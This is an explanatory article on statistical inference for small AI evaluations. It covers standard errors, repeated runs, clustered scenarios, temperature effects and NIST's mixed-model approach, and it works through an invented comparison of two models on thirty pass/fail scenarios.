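# Statistical inference for AI evaluations with few scenarios: confidence intervals and paired model comparisons

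## Background: an evaluation with thirty scenarios

In an AI evaluation, researchers run a model on a set of test items, score each attempt and report the average. A scenario is one test item, such as an exam question, a programming job, or a staged situation in which the model might email a password to the wrong person. A run is one attempt by a model at one scenario. The best-known older evaluations have hundreds or thousands of short questions. Evaluations of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to finish a job, often have only a few dozen scenarios, as do many evaluations of safety-relevant behaviour. With so few scenarios, chance can change the average a lot, and the statistics of small evaluations is mostly about estimating how much.

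### Why scenarios come in dozens

A single good scenario can take a working week to write. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers of open-source software spent more than 40 hours on each task in FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition. Part of that time goes into testing the grader. Each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, writes a correct but unusual one to see whether the grader wrongly rejects it, and writes four more that should receive different scores. The full set has 150 tasks, and the hardest subset has 50.

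*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on operating a desktop computer, has 108 tasks. Building them required mock banks and inboxes, with an imaginary user's records kept consistent across them, and two independent annotators then worked through each task from start to finish. Some candidate tasks are also discarded. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated 120 candidate tasks of long command-line work and kept 46. Where the answers need expert judgement, the experts must also be paid. *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a collection of 510 legal contracts whose annotation cost an estimated $2 million, and puts specialised benchmarks at tens to hundreds of examples per task.

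Running the tasks also takes a lot of money and time. The successor to the 46-task benchmark has 77 tasks with a three-hour limit on each. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate that one pass through it costs about $285 for the cheapest model they tried and about $30,581 for GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page describes a software benchmark with 34 tasks and five runs per task. Each run can last up to 20 hours, so testing one model can take up to 3,400 hours of running time. Repeating every run to reduce noise multiplies the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 sweep of nine models over nine benchmarks, which would cost about $320,000 with eight runs of everything.

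Safety evaluations can be even smaller. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on 12 scenarios. Each scenario needed working email, files or databases, and its own list of 5 to 15 yes/no criteria.

Automation makes larger evaluations easier to build. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) used an automated pipeline to turn recorded coding sessions into 242 tasks, at about 1.77 worker hours per task, including the time spent on rejected candidates. This saves a lot of writing time but does not reduce the cost of running the tasks. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) also automated construction, at $35 to $40 per accepted task, but stopped at 40 tasks because of the combined cost of building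 and running them. Small evaluations will therefore probably remain in use for a while.

### Two models, thirty scenarios

In an invented example, models A and B each attempt the same 30 scenarios once, and a grader marks each run as a pass or a fail.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| A fails | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 30 |

Model A scores 24 out of 30 (80%) and model B scores 18 out of 30 (60%). The gap of 20 percentage points would look large on a leaderboard, but the question is whether it shows that A is the better model.

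A did better on these 30 pairs of runs. But people who commission an evaluation usually want to know how the models would do on the next job of the same sort. The two percentages, 80% and 60%, aren't enough for that, because they don't show whether the result comes from 30 scenarios or 3,000.

The table shows that the gap between the models depends on only a few scenarios. Both models passed 17 scenarios and both failed 5, so those 22 contribute nothing to the difference. It comes entirely from the other eight, the discordant pairs, which one model passed and the other failed. A passed seven of these and B passed one. If B rather than A had passed three of those seven, the models would have tied at 21. In an evaluation of 3,000 scenarios with the same proportions, 300 results would have had to switch in this way to produce a tie, which would rarely happen by chance.

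### Scores with a floor and a ceiling

Pass/fail is the simplest bounded score (a score limited to a fixed range). Each run gets 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, so the average is the pass rate.

Many agent evaluations give partial credit on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench the grader divides a task into K subtasks, gives subtask k a score r<sub>k</sub> between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted average:

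R = (w<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>K</sub>r<sub>K</sub>) / (w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>K</sub>)

The weights w<sub>k</sub> are equal by default. An agent that finishes two of four equally weighted subtasks, half-finishes a third and never starts the fourth scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625.

The third kind is a rubric grade, where a human or a model reads the transcript and grades it on a short scale, often 1 to 5. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an evaluation of how models behave under pressure, a grade of 1 means that the model showed exactly the problematic behaviour. Averaging such grades treats the gap between 1 and 2 as equal to the gap between 4 and 5, which may be a poor assumption for bad behaviour.

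The choice of scale can change the result even when the runs stay the same. On the 46 tasks, Li and colleagues found that the best model, Grok 4.5, had a mean score of 0.51. It reached 0.95 or more on 13 tasks and 1.0 on only 9. Another model, Kimi K2.6, never reached 0.95, so it would score zero on a pass/fail table, yet its mean was 0.25 and it came close five times. Across all 17 models, the pass rate and the mean score agreed only moderately on the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement). A continuous score preserves differences that a pass mark loses. Whether those differences matter depends on the use, since a half-repaired database may be useless to its owner.

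Some graders mix these kinds of score. In FrontierCode, a solution that breaks any essential requirement gets 0 and every other solution gets a weighted score, so the results cluster at zero, with the rest spread above it. The institutes' data-leakage study has several yes/no criteria within each scenario. Those criteria apply to the same run and their results may well be correlated, so 12 scenarios with ten criteria each would not be equivalent to 120 scenarios.

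### Two places where luck comes in

The first source of chance is the choice of scenarios. Another team with the same brief would have written a different 30, and A might have scored lower on them. Statisticians treat the actual scenarios as a random sample from an unlimited pool of possible scenarios, called the super-population. A model's average score over the whole pool is its population mean. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of a paper by Evan Miller, calls this pool the "question universe". The between-scenario variance is the variation in scores that arises because some scenarios are harder than others.

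A model's score on the same scenario can also vary from run to run. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and in a long task one early choice can change everything that follows. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on a set of real software problems and found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. Anthropic's summary describes a score on one question as the model's average over endless attempts at that question, plus a random remainder specific to each attempt. The within-scenario variance measures the spread of that remainder.

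Scores can vary widely between runs of the same evaluation. *AstroAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of space-mission planning, ran one agent three times on the same five cases, with the same model. The agent's average scores, out of 100, were 43.83, 26.87 and 33.99. One case scored 100 every time, while another scored 64.36 and then zero twice. One zero in the first run came from a technical failure before the agent started, so the agent does not account for the whole spread. Five cases is a very small set, but *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also reports wide intervals around average scores after five runs of each set-up.

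In the invented example, each model ran once per scenario, so the table mixes the two kinds of luck. A discordant pair may come from a scenario that A can handle and B cannot. It may also come from a scenario that each model passes half the time, where independent single runs will disagree half the time even though the models are equally able. More runs per scenario would help to tell these cases apart, but would not add scenarios. FrontierSWE's five runs on each of its 34 tasks give 170 scores, but still cover only 34 tasks.

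### The basic statistical terms

Most of the vocabulary is defined by imagining the evaluation repeated thousands of times, each time with 30 new scenarios drawn from the super-population and one run of A on each. A might pass 24 scenarios, then 21, then 26. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of these scores, roughly the typical distance between one evaluation's score and the average of them all. In practice the analyst has only one evaluation and has to estimate the standard error from the variation among its 30 results.

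If each evaluation had a great many independent scenarios, the scores from repeated evaluations would form a bell curve around the population mean, even though each scenario is scored 0 or 1. This is the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper). About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Using the bell curve's cut-offs is called the *normal approximation*. A bell curve extends indefinitely in both directions, but an evaluation score is bounded, so the approximation is worst when there are few scenarios and nearly all of them are passes or nearly all are fails. Researchers disagree about whether 30 scenarios are enough.

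A *confidence interval* is a range around the score, such as the one that recipe gives. *Coverage* is the share of repeated evaluations in which the range contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. If the real coverage is 85%, the interval misses the true value 15% of the time, three times as often as it should. The 95% describes the method over many uses. Once A's interval has been computed, A's population mean is either inside it or not, and it is wrong to say that it has a 95% chance of being inside. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, suggest saying instead that values inside the interval are more compatible with the data than values outside it, provided that the assumptions behind the calculation hold. They also calculate that, under ideal conditions, a second study of the same precision has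 about an 83% chance, not 95%, of producing an estimate inside the first study's interval.

People often misinterpret confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one of these studies, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4, and only about 2% rejected all six.

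The *p-value* for a comparison of A and B is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the two models have the same population mean and every other assumption of the test is true, for instance that the scenarios are independent random draws. In the example, if the test goes by the size of the gap, that means a gap of 20 points or more in either direction. The p-value is not the probability that the models are equal, since the calculation assumes that they are. A small p-value can occur because A and B differ, but also because some other assumption is false or because somebody tried ten comparisons and published the best-looking one. A large p-value does not show that the models are equal, because with 30 scenarios the p-value can be large even when the models differ considerably.

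The *significance level* is a cut-off that the analyst fixes before seeing the data, usually 0.05. If the p-value is at or below it, the difference is conventionally called statistically significant. The *false-positive rate* is how often a test gives a significant result when the models do not differ. This rate should be no higher than the significance level when all the assumptions hold exactly, but it may be higher for an approximate test on 30 scenarios.

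*Power* is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. If A's population mean is ten points above B's, the power of a 30-scenario evaluation is the share of such evaluations in which the test would find a significant difference. Researchers often plan for 80% power. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two teams study a real difference with 80% power each, both find a significant difference only 64% of the time. In another 32% of cases, one team finds a significant difference and the other does not, although neither has made a mistake.

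## The theory of scenarios as a random sample

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works out what follows if the scenarios are independent random draws from the super-population. Nobody draws scenarios that way in practice, and whether the assumption is defensible is a separate question. Under that assumption, most of the formulas follow from a few lines of algebra.

### From single scores to a standard error

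A model attempts n scenarios, once each. Miller writes its score on scenario i as

s<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the scenario mean, the model's long-run average score on that scenario, and ε<sub>i</sub>, which averages zero, is the random difference between this run's score and that mean. If a model passes a scenario 70% of the time, x<sub>i</sub> is 0.7, and ε<sub>i</sub> is +0.3 on a pass and −0.7 on a fail.

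The population mean, μ, is the average of x over the super-population. Since ε averages zero, μ is also the long-run average of the scores. The observed average, s̄, is therefore an unbiased estimate of μ, meaning that over many repeated evaluations the values of s̄ would average to μ.

To find how far a single s̄ tends to fall from μ, start from the fact that variances of independent quantities add up. The sum of n independent scores has variance n × Var(s). Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves Var(s)/n. The standard error is the square root of this. The analyst estimates Var(s) from the observed scores:

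SE = √( [ Σ (s<sub>i</sub> − s̄)² / (n − 1) ] / n )

The divisor is n − 1 rather than n because the analyst has to measure deviations from s̄, and the scores always lie a little closer to their own average than to μ.

A pass/fail score with mean μ has variance μ(1 − μ), so for pass/fail evaluations the formula shortens to

SE = √( s̄(1 − s̄) / n )

Model A in the invented example passed 24 of 30 scenarios, so its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points. This formula divides by n where the general one divides by n − 1, which changes the standard error by less than 2% with 30 scenarios. The 95% interval is s̄ ± 1.96 × SE, or 80% ± 14.3 points, which is about 66% to 94%.

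Some evaluation tools bootstrap the standard error instead. They draw n scores at random from the n observed ones, with repeats allowed, average them, and do this thousands of times to measure how much the averages vary. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average. He wants evaluators to print the standard error in parentheses under every score, with the number of questions beside it.

### Partial credit

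The pass/fail formula gives intervals that are too wide when some scores are fractions. If a score s is between 0 and 1, s² is at most s, so scores with mean m have a mean square of at most m. Their variance is the mean square minus m², so it is at most m − m² = m(1 − m). It equals m(1 − m) only if every score is 0 or 1.

The two formulas can give very different standard errors. If an agent scores 0.4 on 15 scenarios and 0.6 on the other 15, the pass/fail formula gives a standard error of 9.1 points and the general formula gives 1.9. Miller found this mistake in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which used the pass/fail formula even for fractional scores such as F1, a measure that gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. An interval that is too wide seldom leads to false claims, but it can hide a real difference. The two formulas would give closer results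 for a grader like FrontierCode's, which gives many zeros.

### Splitting the variance

The equation s = x + ε also separates the two kinds of luck. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance. The covariance of x and ε is zero, because ε averages zero on every scenario, whether easy or hard. If σ<sub>i</sub>² is the variance between runs of scenario i, and E[σ²] is its average over the super-population, then

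Var(s̄) = ( Var(x) + E[σ²] ) / n

Var(x) is the between-scenario variance and E[σ²] is the within-scenario variance. Adding scenarios shrinks both contributions. Running each scenario K times, and using the average of the K runs as its score, shrinks only the second:

Var(s̄) = ( Var(x) + E[σ²]/K ) / n

Miller illustrates this with a pass/fail evaluation whose difficulty is uniform, meaning that a scenario's pass probability x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The variance of such an x is 1/12. A scenario with pass probability x has a variance of x(1 − x) between runs, and this averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The total is 1/4, which agrees with the pass/fail formula for a mean of one half. With K runs the variance falls to

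(1/12 + 1/(6K)) / (1/4) = (1 + 2/K) / 3

of its single-run value. The last column below applies this to 30 scenarios.

| Runs per scenario | Share of single-run variance left | Standard error with 30 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9.1 points |
| 2 | 67% | 7.5 points |
| 4 | 50% | 6.5 points |
| 6 | 44% | 6.1 points |
| Unlimited | 33% | 5.3 points |

A second run of each scenario reduces the variance substantially, but a sixth reduces it very little. For the same total number of runs, adding scenarios reduces it more. 60 scenarios with one run each would leave 50% of the variance, compared with 67% for 30 scenarios with two runs each. Miller recommends raising K until E[σ²]/K is much smaller than Var(x), after which further runs make little difference.

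Repeated runs may help less in real evaluations than in this example. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the exercise site LeetCode, five times with each of two prompts. Repetition can reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1 + E[σ²]/Var(x), which is 3 in Miller's example. In their data the median factor was 1.34 and the highest was 1.71 (they left out two models with inconsistent settings). Even unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. Most problems were too easy or too hard for a given model. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

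These were short coding problems, and the models ran at a setting that makes their output fairly predictable. Agents on long tasks may well vary more between runs, as the three very different AstroAgentBench averages suggest. Two or three runs per scenario are enough for a rough check. For pass/fail scores, if p<sub>i</sub> is the observed pass rate on scenario i over K runs, the average of p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>) × K/(K − 1) estimates the within-scenario variance. Subtracting 1/K of this estimate from the variance of the p<sub>i</sub> removes the run-to-run noise that remains in them and gives an estimate of the between-scenario variance.

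Cost matters too. If one scenario costs c<sub>p</sub> to write and one run costs c<sub>g</sub>, Zhou and colleagues show that a fixed budget gives the smallest variance at

K = √( (E[σ²]/Var(x)) × (c<sub>p</sub>/c<sub>g</sub>) )

With the variance ratio in their data, about 0.28, the best number of runs per scenario would be about five if a scenario costs 100 times as much as a run. It would be lower for agent tasks with expensive runs.

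Miller gives another way to remove within-scenario variance, which works only for very short answers. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can use the probability that the model assigns to the correct letter as the score. Then ε is zero and repeated runs are unnecessary. This does not work for a model that reasons at length before answering, or for an agent that takes many steps.

### Why runs are not extra scenarios

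The pass/fail formula requires independent draws. Runs of the same scenario share the same x, so five runs on each of 30 scenarios do not count as n = 150.

In Miller's uniform example, pooling the 150 runs gives a standard error of 4.1 points, but the true value is 6.2. In the LeetCode data, where differences between problems made up more of the variance, the pooled intervals were about half as wide as they needed to be to generalise to new problems. Zhou and colleagues found in simulations that pooled intervals contained the population mean only 60% to 72% of the time.

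The correct method is to average the runs within each scenario and then apply the general formula to the 30 averages. Anthropic notes that Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, does this when the user sets its "epochs" parameter, the number of runs per scenario. A bootstrap also works if it resamples whole scenarios with all their runs. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a software library with this option.

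### Lowering the temperature

Evaluators can also make repeated runs agree more closely by lowering the model's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next word, so repeated runs should be nearly the same. Miller advises against changing the temperature merely to reduce noise.

In one of his examples, a model answers true/false questions with a single word. At temperature 1, its probability of answering correctly is uniform between 0 and 1 across questions, as before, so Var(x) is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model is always right on the questions where that probability was above one half and always wrong on the rest. Every x is then 0 or 1, and Var(x) rises to 1/4. Lowering the temperature therefore eliminates the within-scenario variance but increases the between-scenario variance by the same amount.

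With one run per question, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures. Repeating the runs could bring it down towards 1/12 at temperature 1, but can't reduce it at temperature 0. Changing the temperature can also shift the average score, and the evaluation then measures a model that behaves differently from the one people will use.

### Scenarios that come in groups

Many evaluations break the assumption of independent draws. Several questions may refer to one passage of text, or a developer may write one template, such as an email with a suspicious request, and produce five scenarios by changing the names and details. A model that handles one item in such a group, called a cluster, will probably handle the others.

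Miller's solution comes from the social sciences. He assumes that the clusters are independent draws, and lets scores within a cluster be related in any way. The clustered standard error adds a term for every pair of scenarios in the same cluster:

SE<sub>clustered</sub>² = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s<sub>i</sub> − s̄)(s<sub>j</sub> − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different scenarios i and j that share a cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products in the sum are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out and the standard error stays close to the ordinary one. If scores in the same cluster are always identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

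Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three evaluations. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage.

For clusters of equal size there is a simple approximation. With m scenarios in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between scores in the same cluster, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by

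1 + (m − 1)ρ

If 30 scenarios come from 6 templates, with 5 variants each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The variance triples, so the standard error is multiplied by √3, or about 1.73, and the evaluation is as precise as one with 30/3 = 10 independent scenarios. Writing more variants would hardly help, because at this correlation even an unlimited number from the same six templates would only match the precision of 12 independent scenarios.

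The correlation can vary widely between evaluations. MGSM's ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a correlation of 0.74 for a small maths model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made from templates. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points if the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points if they came from only 10.

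On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks from 12 code repositories, the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. The 30 scenarios from six templates would give as much information as about 8 independent scenarios if the correlation were 0.74, and about 26 if it were 0.04. Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. Qiu calculated that 40 SWE-bench tasks from just two repositories give about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

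The analyst also has to decide what counts as a cluster. Anthropic recommends clustering by the unit of randomization, which in a reading test would be the passage. The choice may be less clear in an agent evaluation, because two templates can share a simulated office or an author. *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), warns that drawing clusters too narrowly generally leads to far too many false positives. Drawing them too broadly reduces power and leaves few clusters. One cautious rule in the guide is to use the grouping that gives the largest standard error.

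### When there are only a few clusters

With six templates, the clustered formula itself gives too small a standard error on average, because it again measures deviations from s̄, which depends on the same six templates. With only one template, the deviations in the single cluster add up to zero, so the clustered standard error is zero however uncertain the result is. With G equal-sized clusters, the formula's variance estimate averages (G − 1)/G of the true variance, so with six clusters the standard error is about 9% too small.

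The estimate is also very noisy because it rests on only six cluster totals, and the bell-curve cut-off of 1.96 doesn't account for this noise. Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller (2015) review simulations of the problem in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*. Tests that should have had a 5% false-positive rate had a rate of 11.5% with six clusters and, in a different set of simulations, 20.8% with five.

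No number of clusters guarantees that the usual method is reliable. MacKinnon and colleagues write that it can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones. Very unequal cluster sizes often cause trouble, because a few large clusters can dominate the result.

The simplest remedies are to multiply the variance by G/(G − 1), which Miller's formula omits, and to replace 1.96 with a cut-off from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, which allow for a poorly estimated standard error. For six clusters, the cut-off is 2.57.

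When the clusters are equal in size, these two corrections amount to averaging the scores within each template and treating the six averages as the whole data set. Suppose model A's 24 passes were spread over the six templates as 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 1 out of 5.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 independent scenarios | 7.3 points | 66% to 94% |
| Clustered formula with 1.96 | 11.5 points | 57% to 103% |
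| Six template averages with 2.57 | 12.6 points | 47% to 113% |

The last interval is more than twice as wide as the first, though both come from the same 30 results. Two of the intervals go above 100%, which is impossible for a pass rate, so symmetric intervals are a poor fit for a bounded score with this little data.

Statisticians also use the jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how far the average moves. For equal-sized templates it gives the same 12.6 points, but it tends to be more reliable than the standard formula when sizes differ. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend it alongside the wild cluster bootstrap, which tests a proposed value of the population mean, say 50%. The computer subtracts 50% from every score, then tosses a coin for each template and reverses the sign of all its deviations on tails. It repeats the coin tosses many times, and the p-value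 is the share of repeats with a test statistic at least as extreme as the real one. The confidence interval contains the values that the test does not reject.

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), a study with 22 clusters of tasks, used this bootstrap to check its main result. The p-value rose from 0.0002 to 0.0018, which did not change the conclusion.

With very few clusters, the coin tosses can produce only a few patterns. Five templates allow 32 patterns in mirror-image pairs, which give only 16 different results, so the p-value cannot go below 1/16, or 0.0625. The test can therefore never be significant at the 0.05 level. With six templates, the minimum is 1/32, or about 0.03. For fewer than ten clusters, Cameron and Miller recommend a version that multiplies the deviations by one of six numbers instead of +1 or −1. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb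 (2023), in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, combine the jackknife with the wild cluster bootstrap. In their simulations, the new variants were much more reliable when clusters were few or uneven.

All of these methods estimate the variation between templates using only the few templates in the evaluation. Qiu proposes taking the correlation ρ from another source, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With ten GSM-Symbolic templates, this brought coverage to 93%, compared with 85% for a bootstrap that resampled whole templates. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems were enough to predict the spread of a typical new system's scores. But the correlation differs between models, so a value taken from earlier models could be wrong for an unusual one, and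 a new safety evaluation may have no earlier results to use.

### Which recommendations assume many scenarios

Miller makes five main recommendations, some of which depend more than others on the number of scenarios. The first is to compute standard errors from the central limit theorem, which he says applies to evaluations with "a large number of questions". Anthropic's summary describes evaluations with hundreds or thousands. The variance formula Var(s)/n is correct for any number of independent scenarios, but with only 30, the estimated standard error and the multiplier of 1.96 may be inaccurate. The pass/fail version gives a standard error of zero if a model passes or fails every scenario. A model that passes all 30 would get an interval from 100% to 100%.

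The second recommendation, clustered standard errors, requires many clusters, which is a stricter condition. An evaluation with 300 scenarios from six templates would not meet it.

The third way to gain precision is to reduce the within-scenario variance, by repeating runs or using answer probabilities. This works with any number of scenarios, because the split of the variance is exact for any n. It may be the most practical option when no more scenarios are available, although it cannot reduce Var(x).

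Miller's fourth recommendation is to compare models by their paired differences on the same scenarios. Pairing reduces the variance for any number of scenarios if the models tend to score low on the same ones, but his interval for the difference again uses 1.96. With pass/fail scores, the difference may depend on very few scenarios, such as the eight discordant pairs in the invented example.

The fifth is to calculate in advance what difference an evaluation could detect. His sample-size formula also relies on the bell curve, and based on a worked example, he suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions.

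## Which question the interval answers: these scenarios or others like them

Model A's 80% in the invented example can estimate two different quantities. The fixed-set mean is the average score A would reach on these same 30 scenarios if it attempted each one endlessly. The population mean is A's average score over the whole super-population. Both estimates are 80%, but their intervals should differ because luck in the choice of scenarios adds uncertainty only to the estimate of the population mean.

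Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the fixed-set mean "benchmark accuracy" and the population mean "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *New Report*, a short summary of the paper, evaluators often publish one accuracy figure without making clear which of the two they mean. Most evaluators seem to want the population mean. For example, *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) says the aim of a language-model benchmark is to find out how well a model should do on similar tasks.

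### One average, two standard errors

The observed average differs from the fixed-set mean only because of ε, the random part of each run's score. With n scenarios and K runs of each, the average has variance E[σ²]/(nK) around the fixed-set mean. Its variance around the population mean is larger by Var(x)/n, where Var(x) is the between-scenario variance. The usual standard error is calculated from the spread of the scores, which includes that variance, so it is right for the population mean and too large for the fixed-set mean.

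Suppose A always passes the same 24 scenarios and always fails the other six. Every repeat of the evaluation would then give 80%, so the fixed-set mean is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. The usual interval would still run from 66% to 94%, because another set of 30 scenarios might have contained three or ten that A fails.

The next table uses Miller's example of uniform difficulty again, with 30 scenarios. Its last column shows how often a 95% interval built for the fixed-set mean would contain the population mean if the normal approximation holds.

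| Runs per scenario | Standard error, fixed-set mean | Standard error, population mean | Coverage of the population mean by the fixed-set interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 9.1 points | 89% |
| 5 | 3.3 points | 6.2 points | 71% |
| 20 | 1.7 points | 5.5 points | 45% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.3 points | 0% |

When a confidence interval reflects only the variation between runs, adding runs makes it more likely to miss the population mean. An evaluator who ran every scenario 20 times could report a very narrow interval that misses the mean more often than not. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, for reporting intervals of this kind. Such intervals can be correct for those tasks, but they are too narrow for a claim about command-line work in general.

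To calculate the fixed-set standard error, the analyst estimates the within-scenario variance from the repeated runs of each scenario, divides it by nK and takes the square root. A more obvious method, measuring how much the overall averages of the K complete run-throughs vary, is very unreliable with few runs. In Wang's example of 100 questions with five runs each and results as random as coin tosses, the variance of the estimate was about 500 times larger with the obvious method than with the scenario-by-scenario one.

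Neither method works with only one run per scenario, because the data contain no information about how much runs of the same scenario differ. The evaluator can then report only the usual interval, which will be somewhat too wide for the fixed-set mean.

A clear difference between two models on the fixed set may not hold in the population. Wang imagines 100 true/false questions on which model A is right 50 times and model B 52 times, and both give the same answers on every run. B is better on these questions, and repeating the runs would not change that. But if each model is right on a random half or so of all possible questions, its score on a sample of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of two questions is no evidence that B would do better on another 100.

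### NIST's analysis of 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). They compared three ways of calculating intervals. The "simple average" method divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, whatever the evaluator's target. The "regression-free" method averages several runs per question and uses the variance that suits the target. The third method uses a statistical model, described below.

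On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar scores for each model but intervals of different widths. For benchmark accuracy, the simple-average intervals were much wider than the regression-free ones. For generalized accuracy, the simple-average intervals were valid but the widest of the three, because the other methods gained precision from repeated runs. The statistical model gave the narrowest intervals. NIST points out that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as in Wang's example.

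The statistical model is a generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM, which analyses the runs of all 22 models together. A simple version for pass/fail scores is

log( p<sub>ij</sub> / (1 − p<sub>ij</sub>) ) = a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub>

Here p<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that model i passes question j. The left-hand side converts this probability to log odds, which can be any number, so adding effects can never produce a probability outside the range 0 to 1. The model's ability is a<sub>i</sub>, and b<sub>j</sub> is how easy the question is. The analyst gives each AI model its own a, but assumes that the b values are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. This assumption again treats the questions as a sample from a super-population. Software then finds the abilities and the value of τ that best fit the recorded passes and fails.

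The last step is to convert the ability back into a score. Suppose a model has ability a = 2, and question difficulty has standard deviation τ = 2. The model passes a typical question (b = 0) 88% of the time, a question one standard deviation harder 50% of the time, and a question one standard deviation easier 98% of the time. The harder question lowers the pass rate more than the easier one raises it, so the population mean, which is the average pass rate over the whole bell curve of difficulty, is only about 78%.

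A GLMM also estimates how hard each question is for the models. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty. The method also separates between-scenario from within-scenario variance. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about tables and the other asking whether logical arguments are valid. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question, so extra questions would help more there. Results on the arguments varied more from run to run, so that task would benefit more from extra runs.

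The narrower intervals require more assumptions. The values of b must roughly follow a bell curve. The simple version also assumes that a question is equally hard for every model, apart from differences in overall ability. This assumption could fail badly if one developer had trained its model against a particular kind of misbehaviour. NIST's results show similar scores and more precise intervals when the GLMM is well specified, and the method provides some ways to check that it is.

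Those checks would be weak with 30 scenarios. Even if an analyst knew all 30 values of b exactly, a 95% interval for τ would run from about 20% below the estimate to 34% above it. In practice the analyst knows much less, since a scenario that every model passes could be fairly easy or trivially easy. Testing more models does not help much, because 22 models on 30 scenarios still provide only 30 draws from the bell curve. Testing more models also can't show whether the 30 scenarios are harder than the population. The GLMM sets the average of b at zero, so if all the scenarios are hard, every model gets a lower ability estimate.

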